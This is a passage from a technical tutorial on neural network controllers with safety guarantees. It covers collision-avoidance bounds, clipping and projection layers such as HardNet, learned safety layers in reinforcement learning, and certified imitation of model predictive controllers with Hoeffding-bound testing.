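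Let A(c) be the set of advisories the network could return in cell c. Each advisory a has several possible outcomes, and outcome i has probability pᵢ. Because the aircraft could be anywhere in the cell, an outcome may lead to several different cells c′. The bound for cell c is

P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σ pᵢ · max P(c′).

The calculation takes the worst advisory in A(c) and, for each outcome, the worst cell it could lead to. P is 1 in any cell that includes a near midair collision. An algorithm starts from these cells and updates the others until the values settle.

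Suppose a climb leads to cells with bounds of 0.01, 0 and 0.10, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The bound for a climb is then 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.025. A descent leads to cells with bounds of 0.20, 0.30 and 0, with the same probabilities, so its bound is 0.19. If the network can only advise a climb anywhere in the current cell, the cell's bound is 0.025. If a coarser cell also includes even one point where the network advises a descent, the bound for the whole cell rises to 0.19.

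Katz and colleagues start with one large cell and split it wherever the network could return more than one advisory, down to a minimum size. They then split a cell further if a single outcome could lead to cells with very different bounds or if the choice of advisory makes a large difference. The table shows the effect for VCAS with an intruder descending at 90 feet per second. The bound applies to the worst starting point 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

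| Number of cells | Calculation time after the initial split | Bound on the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

With 340,000 cells, the calculated upper bound is at least 1, so it gives no information about the probability. Almost all of the improvement came from splitting cells whose outcomes were too spread out. The final step, which also split cells where the choice of advisory mattered, reduced the bound only from 0.0305 to 0.0268, probably because the initial split had already separated most of the advisories.

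For the full system, in which the intruder's vertical speed can also vary, the calculation took about ten days. The bound on the probability of a near midair collision was 0.0473 if both aircraft started in level flight and 0.0605 for the worst starting point. These bounds apply to encounters that start in an unfavourable position, with pilots who respond late and accelerate in the wrong direction 20% of the time after an alert, not to flights in general. The calculation uses no test sample, so the bound has no confidence level, but its accuracy depends on the assumed probabilities of the accelerations.

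Katz and colleagues also estimated the probability of a near midair collision for the original table under the same assumptions, and found it only slightly lower than the network's bound. Most of the risk in their model therefore seems to come from the behaviour of the pilots and the intruder, and a safety net that corrected every error in the network would probably reduce that risk very little.

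## A safety layer trained together with the network

Engineers added the corrections to the collision-avoidance networks after training. They can instead include a clipping layer during training, so that the training program adjusts the network to reduce the error of the clipped output. The output stays within the bounds either way because the layer acts last, but the accuracy may differ.

Suppose a model can only fit a straight line, y = wx + c. The target is 0, 2 and 2 at x = 0, 1 and 2, and the bounds are 0 and 2 everywhere. The table compares the line that minimizes squared error before clipping with the line that minimizes it after clipping.

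| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Trained without the bounds, raw output | 0.33 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| The same line, clipped | 0.33 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Trained with the bounds, raw output | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| The same line, clipped | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The first line is a compromise between all three points, and clipping corrects its output only at the last one. The second line fits the first two points exactly, and the layer removes its overshoot at x = 2. *HardNet++* (2026) uses this argument for joint training: training should minimize the error of the output that the machine will receive, because a layer applied afterwards may push the network's output away from its optimum.

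The second line's accuracy depends on the bounds it was trained with. If an engineer later raises the upper bound to 3, its error at x = 2 rises from 0 to 1, while the first line's error there would be only 0.33. A model flexible enough to pass through all three points would fit them without the bounds.

### Correcting several outputs at once

Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, describe a layer for networks with several outputs and constraints that depend on the input. Each constraint limits a weighted sum of the outputs. If y is the list of raw outputs and the rows of a matrix A(x) hold the weights, the constraints are

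L(x) ≤ A(x)y ≤ U(x),

and the layer returns

y + A⁺[ReLU(L − Ay) − ReLU(Ay − U)].

The expression in square brackets is the change required to bring each weighted sum within its limits, which is zero if the sum is already within them. The matrix A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ converts these changes into changes of the individual outputs. With one output and A = 1, the formula becomes y + ReLU(L − y) − ReLU(y − U). This is the ordinary clip, because the middle term raises y to L if y is below L, and the last term lowers y to U if y is above U.

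With several outputs, the layer does not always return the nearest allowed point. Suppose a network sets the power of two heaters. The first may use at most 3 kW, and both together at most 4 kW. The network returns (3, 3), which meets the first limit but exceeds the total by 2 kW. HardNet lowers the total to 4 kW without changing the first heater's power, so it returns (3, 1), although the nearest allowed point is (2, 2).

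If the target is (1, 3), the raw output is 2 kW away from it. The allowed point nearest the raw output is 1.41 kW from the target, but HardNet's output is 2.83 kW from it, so HardNet's correction increases the error even though the target obeys both limits. The proof that clipping never increases the error for a target within the bounds therefore does not apply to HardNet with several outputs. Min and Azizan show that the error can grow by at most a factor that depends on A. For the heaters, this factor is about 6.2.

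The earlier result also holds for a layer that returns the nearest allowed point, if the allowed outputs form a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The raw output, the corrected output and an allowed target then form a triangle whose angle at the corrected output is at least 90 degrees. The side opposite that angle, from the raw output to the target, is the longest, so the corrected output is closer to the target than the raw output is.

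Finding the nearest point usually takes more computation. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) uses an iterative method. For the heaters, it would treat the total power as a separate number and alternate between two easy steps, moving each number towards its allowed range and making the total match the heaters' combined power again. With enough steps, the result comes as close to the nearest allowed point as the engineer likes, but after a finite number it may still exceed a limit slightly. The engineer therefore has to tighten a safety limit by at least the possible excess.

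HardNet's formula needs no iteration, but it works only if there are no more weighted sums than outputs and no sum is a combination of the others. The heater example already has two sums for its two outputs, so the formula would no longer apply if a third constraint required the second heater's power to be nonnegative.

### What the approximation theorem proves

Min and Azizan prove that networks with HardNet's layer can still approximate any target function that obeys the constraints to within any chosen tolerance. The theorem assumes that the inputs come from a closed and bounded region and that A(x) is continuous.

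Known theorems guarantee that a large enough plain network can come within, say, 0.01 of the target everywhere. With one output, clipping does not increase the error, so the clipped network is also within 0.01. With several outputs, the correction may multiply the error by some factor, but that factor is at most K for any input, so it is enough to start from a plain network within 0.01/K of the target.

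The theorem does not support training with the layer in place, because its proof takes a good plain network and adds the layer afterwards. It also does not establish how large the network must be or whether training will find it. It covers only targets that obey the constraints, so the layer still imposes a minimum error when a target lies outside the bounds.

### HardNet's experiments

In the simplest experiments, Min and Azizan fitted functions with one input and one output, for inputs between −2 and 2. The table compares HardNet with a plain network of the same size. The errors are mean squared errors averaged over five training runs.

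| Training data | Plain network: error | Plain network: largest violation | HardNet: error | HardNet: largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 | 1.85 | 3.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Points from the whole range | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 10 points from the whole range, a different function with both bounds | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0 |

HardNet is far more accurate in the first row, where the networks had no examples for 40% of the inputs. But the bounds in this experiment contain a lot of information about the target. At x = 1.5, for example, the target is 0.5 and the upper bound is 0.75. Using the published formulas, we calculate that a model would have an error of 0.16, the same as HardNet's, if it matched the target perfectly between −1.2 and 1.2 and returned the bound everywhere else.

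Clipping the plain network after training would probably have given a similar result, though Min and Azizan did not try it. The plain network violated the constraints at 212 of the 401 test inputs, and only about 160 test inputs lay outside the range of the training data. Its output was therefore probably on the wrong side of the bound at nearly all of those 160, and clipping would have moved it to the bound.

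The second row needs no estimate, because the target lies within the bounds. Clipping the plain network's output after training would therefore have given an error of at most 0.04, slightly better than HardNet's 0.06. In the third row, the same reasoning gives an error of at most 0.14, compared with HardNet's 0.15, if the bounds contain the target. The printed lower bound exceeds the upper bound near x = 1, but this is probably a misprint, because no output could satisfy both bounds there and HardNet had no violations.

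The larger experiments are more favourable to joint training. In one, networks learned to solve optimization problems with 100 variables and 100 constraints, where a lower value is better. A conventional solver reached −14.28 in about 990 milliseconds for the test set, and HardNet reached −13.79 in 26 milliseconds without violating a constraint. DC3, an earlier method that corrects outputs step by step, reached −12.96. The plain network reached −27.42 by violating the constraints.

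In the other experiment, a network steered a simulated wheeled robot past two obstacles by setting its forward and turning accelerations. For safety, these accelerations had to satisfy two constraints that changed with the robot's position and speed. The score combined distance from the goal and effort, so lower was better. HardNet satisfied both constraints and scored 519. A plain network scored 422 but violated the constraints heavily, and one trained with a penalty for violations scored 480 and still violated them.

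This experiment also tested a filter that corrected the commands of a fixed, hand-written controller, which is its closest test of correction at run time only. The filtered controller had a cost of 948, about 83% more than HardNet. But it was never trained to reduce the cost, while HardNet started from the same kind of hand-written controller and trained a network to improve on it. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of training with the layer from the benefit of training in general. A fair test would have trained the same network without the layer and then added the filter.

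*Homogeneous Linear Inequality Constraints for Neural Network Activations* (2019) reports an experiment in which joint training did worse than adding a projection at test time. The jointly trained networks build their output from a fixed set of allowed directions, so it always satisfies the constraints. On a task with images of handwritten digits, they came within 9% of the best possible error, while an unconstrained network with the projection came within 1%. The task was to find the nearest allowed image, which suits a final projection particularly well, but the constrained networks also seem to have been harder to train.

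### When the network gets no signal

Training adjusts a network's parameters using the gradient of the error, which measures how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. Clipping can remove this information. Suppose the bounds are 1 and 4, the target is 2 and the raw output is 5. The clipped output is 4, so the squared error is 4. If the raw output changes to 5.1 or 4.9, the clipped output is still 4 and the error doesn't change. The gradient is therefore zero, so training leaves the network as it is, although the clipped output is wrong by 2.

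Without the layer, the gradient of the squared error would be 2 × (5 − 2) = 6. If training could adjust the raw output directly with a step size of 0.1, the output would go from 5 to 4.4 and then to 3.92. Clipping the network after this training would do no harm, but training it with the layer from the start would leave the raw output at 5 forever.

A zero gradient does no harm if the target is at the bound the network has overshot, as for the straight line at x = 2. It is a problem only if the target lies further inside the bounds. A violated constraint blocks changes in only one direction, so a network with several outputs usually keeps part of the gradient, while a network with one output loses all of it.

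Min and Azizan expect the problem to be rare, because networks learn from many examples at once and the examples share parameters. Suppose a second example has the same target and bounds but a raw output of 3.8, which is inside the bounds. Its error of 1.8 still produces a gradient. If training lowers a constant that both outputs share by 1.8, the second output reaches its target and the first falls from 5 to 3.2, where it is inside the bounds and has a gradient again. If every raw output starts outside its bounds, no example produces a gradient to start this correction.

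They demonstrated the effect with a small network with two outputs, one capped at 0.9. Trained on a single example with a step size of 0.01, the network got stuck before it reached its target. It reached the target when they added a second example. It also reached the target when trained on the first example alone with a step size of 0.1, because the larger steps carried it past the point where the gradient vanished.

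Their other remedy is a warm start. For a preset number of passes through the data at the start of training, the program switches the layer off and penalizes violations. It then switches the layer on, whether or not the raw outputs are within the bounds. Min and Azizan used 100 passes in the optimization experiment. The network can violate the constraints during the warm start, which is harmless in a simulation but makes the method unsuitable for a machine that has to be safe while it learns.

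### Soft-radial projection

Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, replace the clip with a function that never becomes flat. The engineer picks an anchor, a point inside the allowed set. For each raw output, the layer first finds the clipped value along the line to the anchor. It then moves that value closer to the anchor, by less the further away the raw output is. If u is the raw output, u₀ the anchor and q(u) the clipped value, the layer returns

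p(u) = u₀ + r · (q(u) − u₀),

where the factor r depends on the squared distance d² between u and u₀. It has to be positive, increase with the distance, and approach 1 without reaching it. One function that meets these conditions is r = (1 + d²)/(2 + d²). The table shows its effect for bounds of 1 and 4 and an anchor of 2.5. "Slope" is the change in the layer's output per unit change in the raw output, and the gradient is proportional to it.

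| Raw output | Clipped output | Slope of the clip | Soft-radial output | Slope of the soft-radial layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 3.17 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 3.82 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 4 | 0 | 3.995 | 0.0006 |

At a raw output of 5, the network now gets a signal in the right direction. Schneider and Kuhn prove that different raw outputs always give different results, and that the layer blocks no direction of change wherever it has a well-defined slope. They also prove that networks with this layer can still approximate every function that obeys the constraints. But the slope, though never zero, can be tiny. At a raw output of 20, this choice of r reduces the signal so much that training would be very slow.

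The new layer has two drawbacks. It changes outputs that were already allowed, such as 3.5, so an engineer can't simply attach it to a finished network. Its output also never quite reaches the bounds. If the target is 4, the raw output must reach about 14.7 to bring the result within 0.01 of it. This is a problem for controllers that often need an extreme command, such as full braking. Schneider and Kuhn calculate how large the resulting loss can be if something limits the size of the raw output.

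In tests on decision problems, the layer did especially well at choosing investment portfolios. It was also much faster than layers that solve an optimization problem for every output. These results do not show that the layer would beat a clip with a warm start on a control task, where the best command is often at a bound.

### Other kinds of constraints

*Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (2020), by Mell, Brown and colleagues, describes an earlier design that avoids both clipping and zero gradients. It trains a separate predictor for each set of constraints that can apply together, and blends the predictions. Suppose a car must not accelerate when the gap ahead is below 10 metres. One predictor always satisfies this rule and the other is unconstrained. As the gap shrinks towards 10 metres, the weight of the unconstrained predictor falls smoothly to zero, and below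 10 metres only the constrained one is used. The paper tests the design on aircraft collision avoidance, among other problems. The number of predictors can double with every constraint, so ten constraints may require 1,024 of them, while HardNet needs one network.

CAffNet and ShardNet, both from 2026, address constraints that HardNet's formula can't handle. CAffNet allows more constraints than outputs, as when the two heaters have a third limit. ShardNet handles safe outputs that fall in separate regions, such as steering angles that pass an obstacle on the left or on the right.

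*HardNet++* handles curved constraints by replacing the curve with its tangent line at the current output, correcting the output for that line, and repeating. Suppose a heater's current y must satisfy y² ≤ 4, and the network returns 3. At y = 3, the square exceeds its limit by 5 and rises by 6 per unit of current, so the first correction subtracts 5/6 and gives 2.17. The next two give 2.006 and 2.00001. With several constraints, HardNet's correction moves parallel to the boundary of every constraint that is already satisfied, so it may never reach the allowed set. HardNet++ adds a small damping term that lets the correction move in other directions. In the heater example, every step ends slightly above the limit of 2, so the guarantee again requires a small reserve or a final check.

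### A learning agent with a learned safety layer

In all these examples, the constraints are known in advance. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, learn them from data. They use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Such an agent normally learns to avoid an unsafe action only after trying it, which is unacceptable on a physical machine.

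Their layer watches a safety signal, such as a temperature, that must stay at or below a limit C. If c is the current value and a is the list of actions, a small network predicts the next value as

c + g·a,

where g, which depends on the situation, contains the effect of one unit of each action, and g·a is the sum of the actions weighted by these effects. If the agent's choice m keeps the prediction at or below C, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise, the layer looks for the nearest action that brings the prediction down to exactly C.

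The shortest way to lower g·a is to move directly against g, so the corrected action has the form a = m − λg for some positive number λ. Inserting this into the prediction gives c + g·m − λ(g·g) = C, and therefore

λ = (c + g·m − C)/(g·g).

The numerator is the predicted excess over the limit. If it is negative, the layer sets λ to zero. This is HardNet's formula for a single constraint, with learned weights in place of known ones.

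Suppose a data centre is at 26 °C and the limit is 27 °C. One unit of extra computing load raises the temperature by 2 degrees, and one unit of extra fan speed lowers it by 1, so g = (2, −1). The agent chooses 1.5 units of load and 0.5 of fan speed, which would raise the temperature to 28.5 °C. The excess is 1.5 and g·g is 5, so λ = 1.5/5 = 0.3. The layer reduces the load to 0.9 and raises the fan speed to 0.8, which brings the predicted temperature down to 27 °C.

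When there are several safety signals, Dalal and colleagues calculate λ for each and correct only for the signal with the largest λ. This correction is exact if at most one constraint requires one. A ball that rolls into the corner of a room may need two corrections, and the layer would then stop it at only one wall. Dalal and colleagues reported no problems near corners in their tests.

### Results in the four test tasks

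In two tasks, the agent set the velocity of a ball that had to stay close to a moving target, in one dimension or three. In the other two, it steered a spaceship by its thrusters, through a corridor or across a diamond-shaped arena. Touching a wall ended the episode. For each task, Dalal and colleagues first collected 1,000 episodes of random actions and trained the prediction model on them. A network with one layer of ten neurons was enough. They then trained the agent ten times with the safety layer and ten times without it.

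With the layer, no evaluation episode in any of the 40 runs ended in a violation. The comparison agents had no layer and instead lost reward for coming near a wall. All six sizes tested for the penalty zone led to many violations, and no size was best in every task.

The layer also increased the reward. In the ball tasks, the agents with the layer learned much faster and got the most reward. In the spaceship tasks, they were the only ones that learned to reach the target. This was partly because a spaceship gets no reward until it reaches the target, and without the layer it usually hit a wall first and had to start again. The benefit would probably be smaller in a task where collisions don't end the episode, or where the best route runs along the wall.

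### Why the learned layer is no guarantee

With a single action whose effect g is positive, the layer clips the action at an upper bound of U = (C − c)/g, where C is the limit and c is the current value. At 26 °C, with a limit of 27 °C and an estimated g of 2, the bound is 0.5. If the true effect is 2.5, an action of 0.5 raises the temperature to 27.25 °C, even though the layer computed the bound correctly from its estimate. If the model mistakenly estimates g as 0.1, the bound is 10, and the layer allows almost any action. If the model gets the sign of g wrong, the layer sets a lower bound instead of an upper bound.

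The model also doesn't account for inertia, because it always predicts that the safety signal stays the same if the action is zero. A spaceship drifting towards a wall keeps approaching it with its engines off. Dalal and colleagues dealt with this by making the layer intervene early. In the corridor, which is 1 unit wide, the layer began to correct the spaceship at 0.05 units from the wall. In the ball tasks, the layer's limits were 0.1 and 0.9, while the allowed range was 0 to 1. The count of zero violations refers to the wider range, so the ball may have crossed the layer's limits without being counted.

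Even with exact predictions, checking only one step ahead may not prevent a collision. A fast spaceship can be outside the margin now and still be unable to stop before the wall. The formula also ignores the engines' limits, so it may require more thrust than they can deliver. A proof of safety would have to show, as the argument for the following car does, that every permitted action leaves another safe action for the next step.

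A model's low prediction error on test data is weak evidence that a safety layer built on it will work well. Dalal and colleagues found that models trained on episodes that repeated a single action predicted more accurately than models trained on constantly changing actions, but made worse safety layers. A trained agent may also visit situations that random actions rarely produce, such as a long flight at high speed.

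An engineer could restore a guarantee for the next step by proving a limit on the prediction error and subtracting it from C. If the predicted temperature is never more than 0.3 degrees too low, the upper bound in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.35. But the error limit has to hold in every situation, and a small test error does not prove that it does. Dalal and colleagues assume that a critical system has a conservative backup controller that takes over near the safety limits. In such a system, the backup provides the safety, and the layer reduces how often the backup has to take over.

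### How corrections affect the reward

An agent can learn with a correction layer in two ways. The training program can calculate gradients through the layer, as HardNet does, or treat the layer as part of the environment, so that the agent observes only the reward its raw action leads to. Markgraf and colleagues compared the two. Action aliasing, in which many raw actions lead to the same corrected one, occurs in both, but it impaired training more when the gradients passed through the layer, where they can vanish. With suitable remedies, calculating gradients through the layer matched or outperformed the other approach.

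One remedy is to penalize the network when its output has to be clipped. In the example with bounds of 1 and 4, the clipped error has zero gradient at a raw output of 5. A penalty equal to the distance between the raw and the clipped output adds a gradient of 1. With a step size of 0.1, the raw output returns to the bounds after about ten steps, and the clipped error then provides a gradient again. But the penalty also discourages raw outputs beyond the bound when the best action is the bound itself, so it can remove the advantage that the straight line gained from overshooting.

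In tests with a pendulum and a quadrotor, Krasowski and colleagues also found that penalizing each intervention improved training. In the same tests, replacing an unsafe action with a different safe one performed better than projecting it onto the nearest safe one. Projection changes each command as little as possible, but the nearest safe action does not necessarily earn the most reward over a whole episode.

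## A reactor controller imitated within a fixed tolerance

Sometimes the only reliable way to find a safe command is to use a controller that is too slow for the machine. Engineers can then train a network to imitate the slow controller, allowing the network's command to differ from the controller's by at most a fixed tolerance η.

The slow controller is often a model predictive controller, or MPC. At each step, it measures the machine's state and uses a model to predict the effect of possible sequences of future commands. It finds the sequence that minimizes an objective function while keeping every predicted state within its limits. It then applies only the first command and repeats the process at the next step, which lets it correct earlier errors.

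The drawback is that the controller has to solve an optimization problem at every step. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, studied a simulated chemical reactor that receives a new command every 0.1 seconds. Their controller took an average of 0.71 seconds to calculate each command, while a network that imitated it took 3 milliseconds.

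### A band around the trusted controller

If c(x) is the trusted controller's command in state x, the bounds are L(x) = c(x) − η and U(x) = c(x) + η, which are 2η apart. Clipping to these bounds requires calculating c(x), which would make the network unnecessary. Engineers therefore have to show in advance that the network's output stays within the bounds without clipping.

The network's output can still be clipped to constant limits, and the network in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ends with a component that does this. The trusted controller's commands already lie within the machine's limits, so the clip can't increase the error.

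The band encloses the learned controller's output, but not every value in it is necessarily permitted. *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) points out that small imitation errors do not in general guarantee that a machine stays within its limits. The trusted controller therefore has to leave enough room for the machine to stay safe under any error up to η.

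### Tightening the limits to make room for errors

Suppose an MPC plans the flow into the ten-litre tank from the first example, and imitation errors can raise the level by up to 0.1 litres per step. The level could then exceed the plan by 0.1 litres after one step, 0.2 after two and 0.3 after three. To prevent an overflow, the plan must keep the level at or below 9.9 litres one step ahead, 9.8 two steps ahead and 9.7 three steps ahead, which engineers call constraint tightening.

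The growing margin also ensures that the controller can always find another plan. Suppose the plan raises the level to 9.7 litres in three steps, but the network's first command adds 0.1 litres too much. If the controller kept the rest of the plan, the level would reach 9.8 litres two steps later, which is the limit for two steps ahead. The rest of the plan therefore still satisfies the limits and only needs one more command at the end. To make sure that one exists, the designers require every plan to end in a small region around the target state, where they have proved that a simple backup controller is safe.

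How fast the margin grows depends on the machine. Let b be the largest change in the next state per unit of error in the command, and let a be the largest factor by which a difference between two states can grow in one step. After k steps, the real state can differ from the planned one by up to

bη(1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ⁻¹).

The margin is proportional to η. If a is below 1, the margin approaches a fixed value as the plan gets longer. If a equals 1, as in the tank, it grows by the same amount at every step, and if a is above 1, it grows exponentially.

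In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen simulate a drone that moves only up and down, with a = 1.05. They allow an error of 3 newtons in a thrust that ranges from −30 to 30. With a plan of 30 commands, or 1.5 seconds, the upper and lower limits on altitude and velocity must each move inwards by about 9.4 units. This reduces the altitude range from 60 metres to 41 and the velocity range from 50 m/s to 31. With a plan of 50 commands, the limits would each move inwards by about 30 units, and no velocity would satisfy them.

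The reactor's plan has 180 steps. If the possible error grew by 30% per step, it would grow by a factor of more than 10²⁰ over the whole plan. Hertneck and colleagues calculated that an older design by Pin and colleagues, which tightens its limits to allow for this kind of exponential worst-case growth, would tolerate an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹. A network couldn't meet that tolerance in practice, because ordinary computer arithmetic has about 16 digits.

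Hertneck and colleagues avoid this growth by accounting for the controller's ability to correct errors. They show that suitable corrections shrink a small deviation from the plan by at least 0.44% per step, so a is about 0.9956. The corrections use part of the command range, so the limits on commands must also tighten along the plan.

The table shows the effect on the reactor's temperature and concentration, each of which was originally allowed to deviate from its target by up to 0.2. The second and third columns use the study's tolerance, and the last column shows roughly how much of the range would be lost if that tolerance were doubled.

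| Steps ahead | Range lost, η = 0.0051 | Largest planned deviation | Range lost, η = 0.0102 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.200 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 0.196 | 4.3% |
| 50 | 9.9% | 0.180 | 20% |
| 100 | 18% | 0.164 | 36% |
| 180 | 27% | 0.145 | 55% |

If the tolerance η were above about 0.018, no state would satisfy the limits at the end of the plan. The plan must also end in the backup controller's region, which may rule out some smaller tolerances too. If it rules out the chosen η, the designers have to choose a smaller one and start again.

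A larger tolerance makes the network easier to train but leaves fewer starting states from which the controller can find a plan. A shorter plan needs less tightening, but it has to reach the final region in fewer steps, which also excludes some starting states.

In Yu and colleagues' example, a very small tolerance barely restricted the controller. They chose η = 0.00026 for commands between −2 and 2, which, as a share of the command range, is about one-fortieth of the reactor's tolerance. With a plan of only five steps, the tightening removed less than 0.02% of each state variable's range, and only 95 points became infeasible on a grid of starting states 0.01 apart. But to imitate a controller with just two state variables and one command, they used 6 million samples and a network with eight hidden layers of hundreds of neurons each.

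### Training and testing the reactor network

The controller adjusts the coolant flow between 0 and 2 to hold the reactor at a state that is unstable without control. The tolerance of 0.0051 is about 0.26% of this range. Hertneck and colleagues ran the slow controller on a fine grid of states, and it found a plan for about 1.6 million of them, or 62% of the grid. They used these as training samples for a small network with three hidden layers of 2, 50 and 50 neurons.

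A small error on the training samples doesn't prove that the network stays in the band elsewhere. Hertneck and colleagues therefore drew random starting states and let the network control the simulated reactor from each one until the state reached the backup controller's region. They also ran the slow controller at every state along the way, and a trajectory passed only if the two controllers' commands never differed by more than η.

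The network passed on 99.87% of 34,980 trajectories. Hertneck and colleagues conclude from this, with 99% confidence, that the reactor remains stable and within its limits from at least 99% of starting states. The starting states were drawn evenly from all feasible ones, so the result may not apply to a plant that usually starts in a difficult part of that range. But a trajectory that leaves the band may still be safe, because the design covers the worst possible sequence of errors.

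The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a four-core computer. At 0.71 seconds each, the training samples alone would account for about 316 hours. The slow controller therefore still requires a lot of computation, but this happens before the reactor runs and could be split among several computers.

The paper also compares the network with a simple linear controller whose output is clipped to the allowed range of coolant flow. From one starting state, the linear controller began at the opposite end of that range from the network, and its total cost was more than three times as high. Clipping kept its command within the physical limits, but those limits were too wide to correct a poor command.

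### Deriving the Hoeffding bound

The conclusion about all starting states relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. Let μ be the probability that a random trajectory stays in the band, n the number of test trajectories, and m the share of them that stay in the band. A test is misleading if m is much higher than μ.

Let I be 1 for a trajectory that passes and 0 for one that fails. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a positive quantity reaches a given value is at most its average divided by that value. Applied to the exponential of the total number of passes, this gives, for independent trajectories and any s > 0,

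P(m ≥ μ + e) ≤ exp(−sne) · (E[exp(s(I − μ))])ⁿ,

where E stands for the average over all possible trajectories.

The next step is to limit E[exp(s(I − μ))]. At s = 0, its logarithm is zero and has a slope of zero. The second derivative of the logarithm is the variance of a quantity that is always 0 or 1, and such a variance can't exceed 1/4. The logarithm is therefore at most s²/8, so the whole right-hand side is at most exp(ns²/8 − sne). This is smallest at s = 4e, which gives

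P(m ≥ μ + e) ≤ exp(−2ne²).

The same limit applies to errors in the other direction, so the probability that m and μ differ by e or more is at most 2exp(−2ne²). If this is to be at most 1%, the margin e has to be

e = √(ln 200/(2n)).

For 34,980 trajectories, e is 0.0087. The guaranteed probability is 0.9987 − 0.0087 = 0.9900, the 99% that Hertneck and colleagues wanted. This result is right at the limit, since without rounding the network passes the test with up to 45 failures and fails with 46.

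Even with no failures, this test needs 26,492 trajectories, because e must still be at most 0.01. The number is this high because the bound allows for a variance of 1/4, the value for an event that happens half the time. Yu and colleagues instead use a bound that accounts for the observed variance. With 45 failures in 34,980 trajectories, it would guarantee 99.77% instead of 99.00% at the same confidence. Other tests can work with far fewer samples.

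### Adding samples until the test passes

If the network fails the test, Hertneck and colleagues increase the number of trajectories and test again, up to a set maximum. They go back to training only if it still fails at that maximum. The published result only just passes because the procedure stops as soon as the network passes.

The Hoeffding bound covers a single test with a fixed number of trajectories. Repeating the test makes it more likely that a bad network will pass by luck. If the probability of this is 1% in each of ten tests, the probability of a bad network passing at least one could be as high as 10%, and the confidence would fall from 99% to 90%.

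The stated confidence still holds in this case, because the actual chance of passing by luck is far below 1%. A network that leaves the band on 1% of trajectories would do so about 350 times in 34,980, but it can pass only with 45 failures or fewer. The variance at that failure rate is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller than the worst case of 1/4 used in Hoeffding's inequality. With this smaller variance, the bound on the chance of passing is below 1 in 10⁵⁸ for every possible number of trajectories. Even a million repetitions would make no practical difference, provided that the test trajectories were not used in training.

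A test that needs fewer trajectories has less slack, so repeating it can do more harm. One remedy is to divide the permitted risk among the tests. If ten tests share a total risk of 1%, each is allowed 0.1%. Each test then needs about 43% more trajectories to keep the same margin e under the Hoeffding bound.

Yu and colleagues draw a completely new sample for each attempt. When the network passes, they test it once more on another independent sample and accept it only if it passes again. This final test has a fixed size, so its confidence is valid for one run of the procedure. But they recommend restarting the procedure after a failure, and each restart gives a bad network another chance to pass.

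### A robot arm with eleven inputs

The reactor has only two state variables. In *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2020) applied the method to a real robot arm that follows a moving target while avoiding collisions. The network takes eleven inputs, which are the angles and speeds of four joints and the three coordinates of the target, and returns an acceleration for each joint.

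A real arm doesn't move exactly as its model predicts, so the researchers reserve part of the total permitted error for that mismatch and keep the network's error within the rest. They measure the network's error by its effect on the arm's next state, because a difference between two commands matters only if it changes the motion.

They trained a network with 20 hidden layers and about 5 million parameters on roughly 50 million samples. To make the task easier, they required only that the arm avoid hitting itself, not other obstacles. The network calculates a command in about 1 millisecond, 200 times faster than the MPC. It responds to a new target within 40 milliseconds, compared with 400 to 800 for the MPC.

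But the network's error was within the tolerance at only about 90% of the sampled points. This is much too low to guarantee whole trajectories, which requires every point to pass. The arm receives 25 commands per second, so if errors occurred independently, only about 7% of one-second movements would stay within the tolerance throughout. Errors probably cluster in difficult situations, which would raise this share. Nubert and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't support a high-probability guarantee.

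The paper reports no failures in its experiments with the network, although the commands sometimes exceeded the acceleration limits. It attributes these violations mainly to measurement noise, which a fast feedback loop amplified before adding its correction to the network's command. The design did not allow for this noise, so even a network with no imitation error could have exceeded the limits.

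### Covering every state with training points

A statistical test always leaves open the possibility that the network leaves the band from some starting states. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen replace the test with a condition on the training data that covers every state. It relies on two Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. If two states are a distance d apart, the trusted controller's commands for them differ by at most K₁d, and the network's by at most K₂d. Let ε_D be the network's largest error on the training points. The network is within η of the controller in state x if there is a training point x\* no further away than

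(η − ε_D)/(K₁ + K₂).

To prove this, we can go from the controller's command at x to the network's command at x in three steps:

- From x to x\*, the controller's command changes by at most K₁d.
- At x\*, the network's command differs from the controller's by at most ε_D.
- From x\* back to x, the network's command changes by at most K₂d.

The total error is therefore at most (K₁ + K₂)d + ε_D, which is at most η if d meets the condition. As in the argument for monotone functions, sampled values limit the function between the samples, but here the limit comes from the rate of change.

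### What the coverage condition assumes

Two of the quantities are easy to check after training. Engineers can measure ε_D by running the network on every training point, and they can calculate an upper limit on K₂ from the network's weights. During training, Alsmeier and colleagues also rescale the weights whenever this limit exceeds their chosen value.

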